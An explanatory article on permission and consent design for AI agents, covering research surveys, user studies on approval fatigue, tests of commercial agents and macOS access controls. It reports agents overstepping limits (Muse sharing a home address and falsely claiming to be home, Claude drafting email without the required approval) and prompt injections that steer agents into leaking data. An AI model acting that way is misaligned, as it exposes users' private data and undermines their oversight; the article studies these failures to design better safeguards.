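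Code enforces a rule however persuasive a request is, but it can't recognise a situation that the rule's author didn't foresee. Deterministic enforcement also makes only the check predictable. If a language model writes the rules, the same request may produce a good rule one time and a careless one the next, and the code will enforce either.

Coded rules and an AI reviewer work well together if the reviewer can only add restrictions. IronCurtain, an open-source assistant in Michael and Roesner's survey, checks actions with ordinary code and also lets users switch on an AI reviewer. In such a design, an attacker who fools the reviewer still has to get past the code, whereas fooling the reviewer may be enough if it can approve actions in the user's place.

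As of April 2026, the 21 products that Wang and colleagues examined relied mainly on people to limit what the agent could do. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval during the work, and 14 let users write policies, many of which were plain-language files that the agent itself had to interpret and obey. None relied on AI checks against the user's original request, and none let users label data as trusted or untrusted.

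### Effort, precision and enforcement

Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in the research systems. Twelve required little effort from the user, 11 expressed their rules formally, in a notation with a precise logical meaning, and 12 enforced their rules deterministically. They concluded that no system fully achieved all three. PRUDENTIA and AC4A came close, but PRUDENTIA prompts the user too often and AC4A does not specify its formal rules.

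This conclusion seems too strong given their own lists, which place a system called FORGE in all three groups: its users write in plain language, it uses a formal notation, and ordinary code enforces the result. They don't explain why it falls short. Progent also seems to qualify, now that a language model writes its formal rules from the user's request. Neither system can guarantee that the model has understood what the user wanted, so the remaining problem is probably translating the request correctly, more than combining the three features.

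Only six of the 21 research systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it, and two of those six, including MiniScope, allow changes only between sessions. None of the 21 has a mathematical proof that its enforcement code works correctly. Michael and Roesner acknowledge that such proofs are difficult but think they are worthwhile, because verifying this small part of an agent could make the whole system much safer to rely on.

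### Five commercial agents

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. They set up test accounts, gave the agents access to a Gmail account or a local folder, and repeated simple tasks under each available setting. Then they withdrew access and checked whether it had really ended.

| Agent | Who approved actions | What the user couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
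| ChatGPT, chat mode | The user, every time | Approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nobody | Set any permissions for its browser |
| Codex | The user, or an AI reviewer if switched on | Use the reviewer for some tools only |
| Claude | The user, or sometimes an AI reviewer | Switch the reviewer off |
| Claude Cowork | The user | Withdraw access to a folder |

A permission rule that covers only the connector doesn't protect an account if the agent can get in another way. In chat mode, ChatGPT asked before every Gmail action that required permission. In agent mode, it reached the same mailbox through a browser and didn't ask.

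Users could set each of Claude's tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, and Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July. A log in the browser showed that the system had marked the call as not requiring approval. The log is more convincing than Claude's explanation that it had inferred permission from the request, because a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence and outsiders can't see how the system made the decision.

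A draft does little harm, and the user had asked for an email. But "Needs approval" led users to expect a question, and no setting guaranteed one, so they could only block the tool altogether. The same technique was more transparent in Codex, where the AI reviewer was off until the user turned it on.

Claude Cowork's permissions outlasted the task. Once a user had let Cowork read or delete files in a folder, they couldn't revoke that access within the app. A new session started without the permission, but the old one stayed in the history and still had access if the user reopened it. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, the only ways to revoke access were to use the computer's own security settings, where available, or to uninstall the app.

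They reported Claude's automatic approvals to Anthropic on 2 July. Their paper cites news articles they accessed as late as 7 October, but it mentions no reply from Anthropic and no fix for either problem. The latest test it describes took place in July, so Anthropic may have changed one or both since then.

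## Whether approval prompts and standing rules give real consent

When no rule allows or forbids an action, most agent products ask the user to approve it. But only five of the 59 papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed proposed or studied such approval prompts.

A click on "Allow" is consent only if the user understands what the action will do, can refuse it, and is deciding about that action or a kind of action that plainly includes it.

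Suppose an agent booking a dentist appointment is about to email the practice and shows the user only "send_mail: allow?" Users who click "Allow" don't know that the message mentions their anxiety medication, so they haven't agreed to disclose it. If the prompt shows the whole message but "Deny" cancels the booking, they can refuse only by giving up the appointment. And if they chose "always allow" for mail in March, mainly to stop the prompts, they haven't decided anything about a message the agent sends to their employer in October.

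A standing rule can be real consent. Someone who tells an agent never to read private messages has made a decision about a kind of action, and can understand that decision without seeing each case.

### Approval fatigue

People who must answer many prompts tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. According to Wang and colleagues, asking the coding agent Claude Code to restructure a program's login system can trigger dozens of prompts. Most prompts concern harmless steps, so "Allow" is nearly always the right answer, and stopping to investigate delays a task the user wants done. Users get into the habit of clicking "Allow" and do the same on the rare prompt that matters.

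Older software had the same problem. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that only 17% of Android users paid attention to an app's permissions when installing it. Windows Vista asked users before making changes that needed administrator rights, and Microsoft reported that home users approved 89% of those prompts. Cookie notices ask similar questions across sites, and accepting is often the quickest way to reach the page.

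Agents make approval prompts more frequent and harder to answer. According to *Contextual Agent Security* (Bagdasaryan, 2025), user confirmation was imperfect but good enough for systems that could do little, and only in limited settings. For example, whether an agent should delete an email depends on the email's content, why the user wants it deleted, and whether the account is for work or private use.

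Standing permissions don't necessarily show what people want either. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of consent for agents that use MCP tools, 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. Only three read prompts carefully. The sample is too small to give precise rates, but an agent that treated all those clicks as considered decisions would often be wrong.

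### A simulated day with seven oversteps

One way to avoid repeated prompts is to let people write their own rules in advance. None of the 13 papers on written rules that Wang and colleagues reviewed called for ordinary users to write them, so there was little evidence about how well this would work. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested the approach on 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry.

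The participants supervised an AI assistant through a scripted day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with the trip budget. No real money or accounts were involved. Each participant used one of three designs:

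- **Approve everything:** 34 people allowed or denied each action.
- **Automated review:** 44 people decided only on actions that an AI model had referred to them. The model, Claude Sonnet 5, had judged every action before the study, allowing eight and referring ten.
- **Standing rules:** 35 people first chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

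All three designs described the actions in the same plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

| | Approve everything | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules let through the most overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of it than those asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than those with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed most of the necessary actions under every design, so the weaker protection was not a trade-off for getting more done.

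In automated review, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, so the 53.9% figure consists entirely of people's own refusals. The participants approved nearly half of those referrals.

Most of the overreach that got through did so because participants approved it when asked. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for every category. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. The "allow" rules let another 15 through, and the "never" rules blocked the remaining 31.

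The next table shows how often people approved each overreach action when a prompt asked them about it.

| Overreach action | Approve everything | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
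| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The last column includes only people whose rule was "ask". Those who chose "never" saw no prompt, so the rest may have been more permissive to begin with. That can't explain the whole difference, because 60% of the overreach actions went ahead across the entire rules group, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action.

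### Preference and commitment

Yan concludes that stating a preference is different from making a commitment. Someone who chooses "ask" expresses a wish to decide case by case but decides nothing in advance. Participants made a decision in advance in only 26 of the 140 rules. The design was meant to replace hurried decisions with considered ones, but most participants used it to postpone deciding.

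Participants had some reason to choose "ask" over "never". "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride along with the lounge pass, and the "never" rules did block 11 necessary actions across the group. But the breadth of the categories doesn't fully explain the choice. Both actions involving private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without affecting the day's tasks, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known that in advance, and might have wanted the assistant to read a message on some other day.

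The argument explains why rules offered little protection, but not why they seemed to make matters worse. If "ask" only returned the decision to the user, people who wrote rules should have approved about as much as those who didn't. Perhaps people who have just set rules assume that anything reaching them has already passed a check, but Yan says the experiment can't identify the cause. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since the people who answered the most prompts also refused the most overreach.

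A user who approves overreach may still have given real consent. The study classified actions by whether the assigned task required them, so an action could count as overreach even if the user welcomed it. Most people in every group were happy for the assistant to call the airport, and someone who accepts $12 insurance after reading the offer may want the insurance.

Before the simulated day, participants said whether an assistant should take certain kinds of action automatically, only after asking, or never. In the rules group, 56 of the overreach prompts concerned something the participant had said the assistant should never do. Participants approved 24 of them, and 17 of the 35 people did so at least once. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the details. But since about half the group approved something they had rejected a few minutes earlier, a single click is a weak guide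 to what a person wants.

Participants reported high control under all three designs, with no reliable difference between the rules group and the others.

The experiment used imaginary money, which may have made people more willing to approve purchases. It also simulated only one day, so it can't show how they would revise their rules after a month. The designs differed in several ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of writing rules.

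Assignment to the groups wasn't fully random, because 19 of the 35 people in the rules group joined in a later round of recruitment that put everyone in that group. Among the 94 participants from the original, randomised round, the differences were larger, at 25 and 19 points, but only 16 of those people were in the rules group. The study also has a single author and had no formal ethics review. However, Yan registered the main outcomes and exclusion criteria in advance and released the materials, so other researchers could repeat the study fairly easily. The analysis of what happened at the prompts was exploratory and most needs repeating.

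### When "never" reaches a real tool

A rule against deleting things works only if the software can identify which tools delete. In the experiment, a researcher had checked the category of every action by hand. A real agent would have to classify unfamiliar tools made by many companies.

Yan built software that sits between an agent and its tools. When the agent discovers a tool, Claude Sonnet 5 reads its name, description and expected inputs, and assigns it to categories. Ordinary code applies the user's rules whenever the agent calls the tool. To test the classifier, three people labelled 120 tools from a collection of 538, a sample chosen to include many ambiguous or high-stakes tools.

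With a simulated "never" rule for each type of action, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% that it should have allowed. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions or blocks to 7%. The classifier was often confident when it was wrong, so this safeguard caught few of its mistakes.

The classifier was also inconsistent. When the test repeated the classification ten times, the action labels changed for five of ten difficult tools but for none of ten clear ones. Because the classifier uses a tool's general description, it can't distinguish harmless calls from dangerous ones if the same tool can make both. For example, a "manage files" tool might rename a photo or erase it.

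The 14% figure comes from a deliberately hard collection of tools, so everyday tools might produce fewer errors. Dishonest tools could produce more, since the test didn't include misleading descriptions or prompt injection. A user who has chosen "never" can reasonably consider the matter settled, so missing a tool that the rule should cover breaks a promise to them, whereas missing a prompt does not.

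### Predicting what the user would say

If people tire of prompts and hesitate to commit to rules, software could learn to answer for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explored this in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, with 205 people in the United States. They asked participants to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide whether it could share particular data with particular tools, such as a Social Security number with a tax service. Participants could answer "always share", "share but ask next time", "don't share but ask next time" or "never share". A quarter of the permission questions included data the tool didn't need.

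Participants were poor at spotting unnecessary data. Only 3% never shared more than a task required, and nobody gave the appropriate answer every time. Their choices depended heavily on whether they understood the task. They shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought it was needed, but refused 62.5% of the time when they recognised that it wasn't.

The researchers then combined two ways of predicting people's answers. OpenAI's o3-mini model read a person's earlier choices, along with details such as their age range and attitude to privacy. A second model looked for people who had made similar choices, as online shops do to recommend products. The researchers tested the combination on 7,563 decisions by 181 of the participants, predicting answers to questions it hadn't seen.

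The system correctly predicted people's decisions 85.1% of the time. However, it wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused, or about 350 disclosures to which they had answered "never". Accuracy rose to 94.4% when Wu and colleagues counted only high-confidence predictions, but those covered just 25.9% of the requests, so the user would still have to decide the rest.

The headline accuracy is less impressive next to a simple guess. About 69% of the tested decisions were "always share", so a program that always shared would have been right that often. The predictor did slightly worse, at 66.9%, when it had no record of a person's choices. With decisions from one to four earlier requests, its accuracy rose to 77.7%. The method therefore seems to learn something useful about individuals, but a new user would get little benefit at first.

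The test also left out everyone's "ask next time" answers, which made up more than half of the responses on average, so it measured only how well software can predict decisions that people were ready to make permanent. A personal agent would also need to predict many answers that people preferred to leave open, as most of the rule-writers did in the simulated day.

Even a perfect prediction wouldn't be consent, because the user hasn't decided anything. A predictor trained on people's clicks may also learn their habit of sharing too much. Its predictions could help as suggestions that the user confirms, and Wu and colleagues assume that users can reject its decisions. Michael and Roesner, however, identify two research proposals that turn a user's answers into lasting rules without letting the user prevent or reverse the change.

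### Comparing designs in Janus

These experiments used different tasks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test bed that runs different permission designs on the same agent. Its Janus-Core component lets researchers swap designs, and Janus-Harness tests them automatically. The team built six "permission assistants", which involve the user in different ways, and tested them in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user.

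Researchers found that user input can greatly strengthen privacy and security, and that AI help can reduce the mental effort of making decisions. Fatigue affected the results enough that they advise designers to plan for it. No design was best in every situation.

One of their examples shows why an agent can't always decide alone. If someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion, perhaps only the user knows whether the sender is a cousin or a stranger. A general rule doesn't solve this. One of the six assistants turns a single decision into a broader rule, but according to Yan, the simulations showed that such a rule may not fit a later case. If the user agreed to send a cousin the details and the assistant turned that into "share event details with anyone who asks", a stranger who asked would get them too.

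Simulated users let researchers repeat a test easily and vary one habit at a time, but they can behave only as their designers expect. A simulation would probably not have revealed that people who write rules later approve more overreach by the agent, because nobody had reason to build that behavior in.

### Ways to ask less often

Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off between burdening users and protecting them. Approval prompts take effort to answer but can stop any action. "Always allow" reduces the burden by quietly widening what the agent may do. None of the approaches they reviewed combined a low burden with strong protection, but several designs might improve the balance.

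An agent can show the user its whole plan and ask for approval once. For the dentist appointment, the plan might be to look up free hours, email the practice and add the appointment to the calendar. The user would probably notice an extra step, such as searching the mailbox for insurance letters, more easily in this short list than in the ninth prompt of the morning. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system that can draft permissions from a request or plan and let the user review and change them before they take effect.

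Planning is also a good time to clear up ambiguities, since the user is already thinking about the task. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on software tasks in which letting agents ask clarifying questions improved their success by up to 74%. But plans change, and if the practice turns out to have closed, the user's approval shouldn't extend to emailing a different one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, recommends that boundaries stay in place when an agent changes its plan.

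Another option is to ask only about risky actions. Wang and colleagues point to RTBAS, a research system that does this. In controlled tests it stopped every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2%, but none of the products they examined used the approach. Someone also has to define "risky". Muse and dots both ask before sensitive actions, but a provider that counts only sending and paying as sensitive would let its agent read bank statements without asking. Even when screening identifies the right actions, people may still approve them. In the simulated day, automated review identified all the overreach, and people approved 46% of it.

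Designers can also make standing permissions narrower. *Options, Not Clicks* tested ConLeash, a system in which "Always Allow" covers only a defined boundary, such as a particular resource, instead of everything a tool can do. Participants chose this narrower option 3.5 times as often as they chose the unrestricted version in an ordinary interface. The system could allow 41.9% of tool calls automatically because the user had already approved a boundary that covered them. Some people may still have clicked out of habit, but a rule such as "always allow mail to this dental practice" limits the damage from a careless click. Yan suggests that an agent could detect repeated approvals for one recipient and offer a rule for that recipient alone.

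Prompts can also describe consequences instead of commands. "Tell the practice that you take anxiety medication" is much easier to judge than the name of a mail function and a block of text. Browser security warnings offer some evidence that better design helps. Wang and colleagues report that people heeded them much more after designers simplified the wording, showed the warnings less often and made the safe choice automatic.

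Plain wording alone doesn't seem to be enough, though. All the prompts in the simulated day described consequences, and people still approved between 40% and 67% of the overreach they were asked about. The prompts left out whether the action was part of the task. Wu and colleagues found that people were far more likely to refuse to share data they knew was unnecessary, which suggests that this information would help. A prompt could therefore add "You did not ask for this" or "The appointment can be booked without it". That statement should come from a check against the original request, because an agent that has misunderstood the task or followed an injected instruction will probably misjudge what the task needs.

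*Let the Agent Do It?* found that users also care whether they can undo an action, so a prompt should show whether it is reversible. For reversible actions, Yan proposes that the agent proceed after a short countdown unless the user cancels. This saves a click but weakens consent, since a user who is asleep or driving hasn't agreed by staying silent.

### Do more prompts mean more control?

Each prompt gives the user a chance to say no, and in the simulated day, people who were asked to approve every action blocked the most overreach. But they blocked only about six percentage points more than people with automated review, and they answered eight more prompts, all about necessary actions. The groups were too small to show whether a difference of that size in blocking is real.

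The extra questions also take time. People who approved everything spent about eight seconds on each decision. At that speed, answering 200 questions a day would take about 26 minutes, and few people would keep reading as carefully as participants who knew they were in a study.

Wang and colleagues argue that people should stay involved because a model lacks information only the user has, and this is a good reason. Their other argument, that the products' reliance on human decisions is large-scale evidence for keeping people involved, is weaker. Approval prompts are easy to build and let a company say that the user agreed, so their popularity doesn't show that they work.

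The opposing argument is that fewer prompts don't give users more control either, because the decision moves to a model or a vendor. This happened with the phone-operating agents tested in *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), which answered permission pop-ups without involving the phone's owner. When told to consider whether the task needed a permission, the more permissive models granted fewer unnecessary ones. A stricter four-step instruction almost eliminated unnecessary grants, but it also made the agents refuse many permissions that their tasks required.

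Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents often leave users to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they have little control over. The reviewer can be more permissive or stricter than the user wants. Claude sometimes approved a draft under a setting that was supposed to make it ask first, and ChatGPT refused the researchers' request to send a harmless email that they had worded like a prompt injection.

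But removing a prompt doesn't always hand the decision to someone else. The 16 "never" rules in the simulated day blocked 31 overreach actions without interrupting anyone, and the people who wrote the rules had made the decision themselves. The rules also blocked 11 actions that the tasks needed, so a product would have to allow exceptions. A "never" rule remains a commitment if users have to lift it themselves, but it becomes an "ask" rule if the agent can request an exception whenever the rule blocks an action.

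## How an agent's permissions grow, and how to limit that

An agent that can't ask for exceptions may still end up able to do far more than its user decided to allow. Permission escalation can start without an attacker. One of the best-known cases involving a personal agent began with an ordinary setting and a second-hand keyboard.

### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto technology reviewer, let Meta's Muse agent handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) retells the Guardian's account of what followed. A buyer named Usman asked whether a keyboard was still available and immediately got the reply "Yep still available!" They agreed on a price, and Muse sent him a Toronto address. Several hours later, Usman arrived with his wife and daughter and texted that he was there. Muse replied "yep I'm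 here!", although Robb was out.

Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users — but not in a good way* reports that Usman had driven half an hour to get there. He gave up after 20 minutes. An hour later, Robb's account sent him an apology saying that Robb had "got tied up". Usman thought he was writing to Robb the whole time. Robb didn't know about the conversation, the price or the visit, and didn't send a message he had written himself until 24 hours later.

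Robb told the Guardian that he had entered his address as the pickup location but had never given Muse permission to share it. According to Grantham-Philips, he later learned that Muse could share it because he had chosen "always allow" when he first gave the agent access to his Marketplace profile. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) describes this choice as a standing message setting and reports that Robb expected to be asked for approval again before anyone visited.

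The table compares what the setting apparently authorised with what Robb understood.

| What Muse did | Did the setting cover it? | What Robb understood |
|---|---|---|
| Said the keyboard was available | Yes | Muse would deal with buyers' questions |
| Accepted a low offer | Apparently | Muse would check with him first |
| Gave out his home address | Yes | Muse would check with him first |
| Said he was at home | Only in that it was a message | He didn't know anyone was coming |

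All four actions send a message to a buyer, so software that checks only the operation can't distinguish between them. Robb had authorised the messages but had not consented to the visit. The false "I'm here" is a separate failure, because permission settings can't ensure that an agent's statements are true.

Meta contacted Robb, who discussed what had gone wrong with David Singleton of the company. Meta said publicly that Muse usually asks for permission (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*). That may well be true, but it doesn't help someone who has chosen "always allow", because that setting is meant to stop the questions. Robb disconnected Muse from most of his apps, though he said he would consider using it again.

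### Other ways an agent gains authority

Robb's case combined a broad first grant, a standing permission and an approval that carried over into a new context. He gave the permission while setting up an agent to answer buyers, and it still applied when the conversation turned to where he lived. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech compared using an agent to giving someone "your keys and a to-do list". The access people give an agent is usually much broader than its tasks require.

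Updates can also widen a permission the user has already given. Suppose a user has chosen "always allow" for a calendar connector, and its developer later adds an operation that invites other people to meetings. If the permission covers the whole connector instead of a fixed list of operations, the agent can use the new operation immediately.

Agents can also start sub-agents to handle parts of a task. The easiest way to build a sub-agent is to give it all of its parent's permissions. A sub-agent that only has to find the dentist's opening hours could then also read the mailbox. Because it reads web pages, a prompt injection on one of them could exploit all of that access.

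The growth that is hardest to notice comes from combining permissions. Suppose a user lets the agent read private mail in March to find flight times, and lets it send messages in June to write to the dentist. If one of the emails contains a diagnosis that the user has never mentioned to the agent, the agent could now include it in a message.

| The agent may | Learn the diagnosis | Write to the employer | Tell the employer the diagnosis |
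|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Yes | No | No |
| Send messages | No | Yes | No |
| Do both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The user made two sensible decisions three months apart, and neither was about telling an employer anything. The agent could still reveal the diagnosis to the employer, even without an attacker, by mentioning it when explaining why the user will be late on Tuesday.

An agent that can read r private sources and send through s channels has r × s possible routes for disclosing private information. Four sources and three channels give 12 routes. Adding one more channel creates four more, but the user sees only one new switch on the settings page.

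### One switch for the whole computer

On a Mac, an agent may be able to reach many apps without a connector for each. Full Disk Access, a macOS permission, largely bypasses the protections around private data so that backup programs can copy everything. On 2 October 2026, Apple warned that some developers' use of this permission could put people's messages, mail, files and browsing history at risk, and that users might not fully realise this (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*). It promised that people would be able to grant such access only "with very explicit user action" (quoted in Moren, 2026, *Apple is changing Full Disk Access in macOS*). Apple expected the risks to grow as agents became more capable, but it didn't name any agent and had not yet explained how the new controls would work.

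The notice came soon after a dispute about Muse. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. magazine, reported that the agent had watched notifications on his Mac, including those from Messages, without his permission. Meta's Andy Stone replied that the Messages integration was "entirely opt-in", and that users have to turn on both Full Disk Access and a Messages connector in Muse. Aten said he hadn't granted those permissions.

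Manton Reece, who develops the Mac app Micro.blog, tested part of Meta's explanation. In *Muse privacy and trust* (2026), he describes adding code to his app that tried to read the Messages database. macOS blocked it because the app didn't have Full Disk Access. When he tried to reach the database by controlling another program that did have access, macOS displayed a prompt that he thinks Aten would have noticed. Reece concluded that Muse had invented its explanation about reading notifications, and that it probably doesn't read the database without permission.

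This makes Meta's account more plausible, but it doesn't show what happened on Aten's Mac. Aten may have granted the access without realising it, or Muse may have found the messages by another route. The Mac's settings may not resolve such questions either. In *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (2026), the Mac developer Michael Tsai reports that customers still ask him for help because an app they have added for Full Disk Access doesn't appear in the list. A dated log of each grant and use of access would be much better evidence than the agent's explanation or anyone's memory.

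Meta's own staff have had similar surprises. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) reports that one employee received a reminder from Muse on her personal phone to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. According to *An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026), Meta described the cases that staff had raised as isolated incidents. Signal's encryption protects messages as they travel between devices, but it can't hide them from other software that can read the receiving device's screen or notifications.

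### Choosing apps and folders in macOS 27.3

Apple introduced the promised controls on 16 November, in the second beta of macOS 27.3. In version 27.2, a single switch called "Device Control and Data Access" lets an app read and send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app, among other things. The beta splits this switch into "Accessibility", for assistive technology, and "System & App Protection Override", for apps that automate others (Hackett, 2026, *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*). With the second setting, a user can let an agent control Mail but not Messages.

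Full Disk Access now has a narrower option as well. Tsai describes the steps:

1. The user adds the agent's app in System Settings. The default button is "Choose Folders", which limits the app to the folders the user picks.
2. To grant everything, the user has to click "Bypass System Protections" instead.
3. macOS then lists the types of data the app could reach, with a red "OK" button that the user must click for each.
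4. Only after that can the user turn on Full Disk Access, enter a password and confirm the change.

Most approval prompts make the broadest grant the easiest to choose. Apple has reversed this, so someone who clicks through without much thought will probably end up choosing specific folders. Users can also make an app ask each time it needs access, and an indicator shows when one app is controlling another (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*). Early testers complained that they couldn't dismiss the indicator even for apps they trusted. A command apparently turns it off (Viticci, 2026, *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*). An agent that can run commands might be able to turn it off too.

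The new controls leave some large gaps:

- **Old grants:** Existing permissions stay in force, so an agent that received Full Disk Access in September keeps it until the user removes it.
- **Requests:** An app can't tell macOS which folders it needs or find out which ones it has received. Apple advises users who aren't sure what to choose to contact the developer.
- **Reading and writing:** There is no read-only option. An agent that needs to look something up in a folder also gets the ability to change what is there.
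- **Apple's own assistant:** Viticci has some sympathy with critics who point out that Siri AI has comparable access without going through the same steps.

The missing request is probably the most serious of these problems for least privilege. The developer knows which folders a task needs, but the user has to guess. A user who guesses too narrowly gets an agent that doesn't work, and may then grant everything to fix it. Kevin Grant, whom Tsai quotes, would prefer apps to present the combinations they need in terms users understand.

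Choosing which apps an agent can control also doesn't limit what it can do within each app. An agent that controls Mail can both read and send email, so access to Mail alone is enough for it to disclose the diagnosis.

### The subset rule

A simple rule would stop an agent's permissions from growing on their own. Let P_t be the set of actions the agent may take at step t, and let U_t be the set of actions the user knowingly adds at that step. Then

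P_(t+1) ⊆ P_t ∪ U_t

The symbol ⊆ means "is a subset of", and ∪ combines two sets. If the user adds nothing, U_t is empty and the rule becomes P_(t+1) ⊆ P_t, so the agent's permissions can stay the same or shrink but can't grow. Applying the rule from the first step to step n gives

P_n ⊆ P_0 ∪ U_0 ∪ U_1 ∪ … ∪ U_(n−1)

Everything the agent may do at step n therefore comes from the first grant or from something the user added later. For a sub-agent with permissions C_t, the matching rule is

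C_t ⊆ P_t

This has to hold at every step, not only when the sub-agent starts, so that the sub-agent also loses any permission withdrawn from the parent.

In the dentist task, P_0 might contain two actions: looking up free hours next week and writing to the practice. When the practice offers Tuesday at ten, the agent can't add the appointment to the calendar until the user adds that action. A sub-agent that compares the offered times with the calendar receives only the free hours. If it reads a malicious message, it still can't send anything.

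Progent's solver already applies a test of this kind when an agent's rules change. But the test is useless if the agent can edit the record of its permissions or answer the prompt in the user's place. The first used to be possible on macOS, where an attacker with Full Disk Access could alter the database that stores the user's privacy settings and so gain other permissions. macOS 27 moved the database to a protected location. *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* describes this as a welcome change because it closes that route.

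The rule limits the growth of permissions but not the size of P_0. Robb's "always allow" would have satisfied it, because every message Muse sent fell within the first grant. The sets must list actual operations, since an update can expand what a label such as "calendar" covers. The rule also applies to each action separately, so if P_0 contains both reading mail and sending messages, the agent can disclose the diagnosis without gaining a permission.

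### Making each grant smaller

Because the subset rule can't correct a first grant that is too broad, that grant needs limits. A narrower version of Robb's might have looked like this, with an invented price:

```
Allow: send Marketplace messages
    purpose:       sell the keyboard
    recipients:    people who ask about this listing
    lowest price:  $80
    ask before:    accepting an offer, sharing an address,
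                   agreeing to meet
    ends:          when the keyboard is sold, or after 14 days
```

**Expiry** is the easiest limit to enforce, because ordinary code only has to compare two dates or check whether the task has ended. For the user who allowed mail access for a flight in March, it would have ended that access before the agent could send anything in June. It wouldn't have helped Robb, whose trouble began soon after he gave the permission. Very short expiry periods create more renewal prompts, so it makes sense to end a grant with its task when the task has a clear end.

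**Purpose limits** are harder to enforce because code can't determine why an agent is doing something. It can check proxies for the purpose, such as the listing and the recipient. The system can also tie the grant to one task, so that the agent can't use Marketplace messages while booking a dentist appointment. But the agent could still tell a buyer something irrelevant and private during the sale. Detecting that would take an AI reviewer, which could make mistakes.

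**Spending caps** suit code well because they are numbers, but the details matter. A limit of $50 per purchase still allows 20 purchases for $1,000. A cap on the total works only if the code checks that

money spent + payments pending + new price ≤ cap

The subset rule doesn't limit how much sub-agents can spend in total. If a parent with a $100 budget starts three sub-agents and gives each a $100 limit, no single limit exceeds the parent's, but together they could spend $300. The parent therefore also has to divide its remaining budget among them.

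A seller's minimum price works in much the same way, provided the agent accepts offers through a separate operation that includes the amount. If the agent can agree to a price in an ordinary message, the code has to detect the agreement in the text, which is much less reliable and may be why a stated minimum doesn't always hold.

**Re-confirmation** means asking the user again when the context changes in a way that matters, such as when there is a new recipient, a new kind of data or a new commitment like an in-person meeting. For Robb, it would probably have been enough to ask once whether to give Usman his home address so that Usman could collect the keyboard that evening. Code can recognise a stored address in an outgoing message, but not a description of the building. One question per sale is far less likely to cause approval fatigue than one per message.

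**Easy revocation** requires a single page that lists each grant, when the user gave it and when the agent last used it. Turning off a grant should take effect at once, including for running tasks and sub-agents. Claude Cowork fell short of this in the summer, when it gave users no way to withdraw access to a folder within the app. The outside service should also cancel the login it issued to the agent, because removing a connector from a list may leave that login valid.

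### Prompts that show what an action completes

None of these limits deals fully with permitted actions that combine into something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests an approval prompt designed for this. In its main example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A prompt injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains the raw rows.

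Their system, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, keeps a record of where each file came from. The record comes from the tool calls themselves, never from the agent's description of them. If L(z) is the set of sources behind a file z, and the agent makes a new file z′ from files z_1 to z_k, then

L(z′) ⊇ L(z_1) ∪ … ∪ L(z_k)

Like the labels in FIDES, the sources carry over to the new file, even if the agent used only part of each original. This cautious approach will sometimes link a harmless file to sensitive data. Before an action with outside consequences, the system compares these sources with the user's restriction and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or, if the record is incomplete, unknown.

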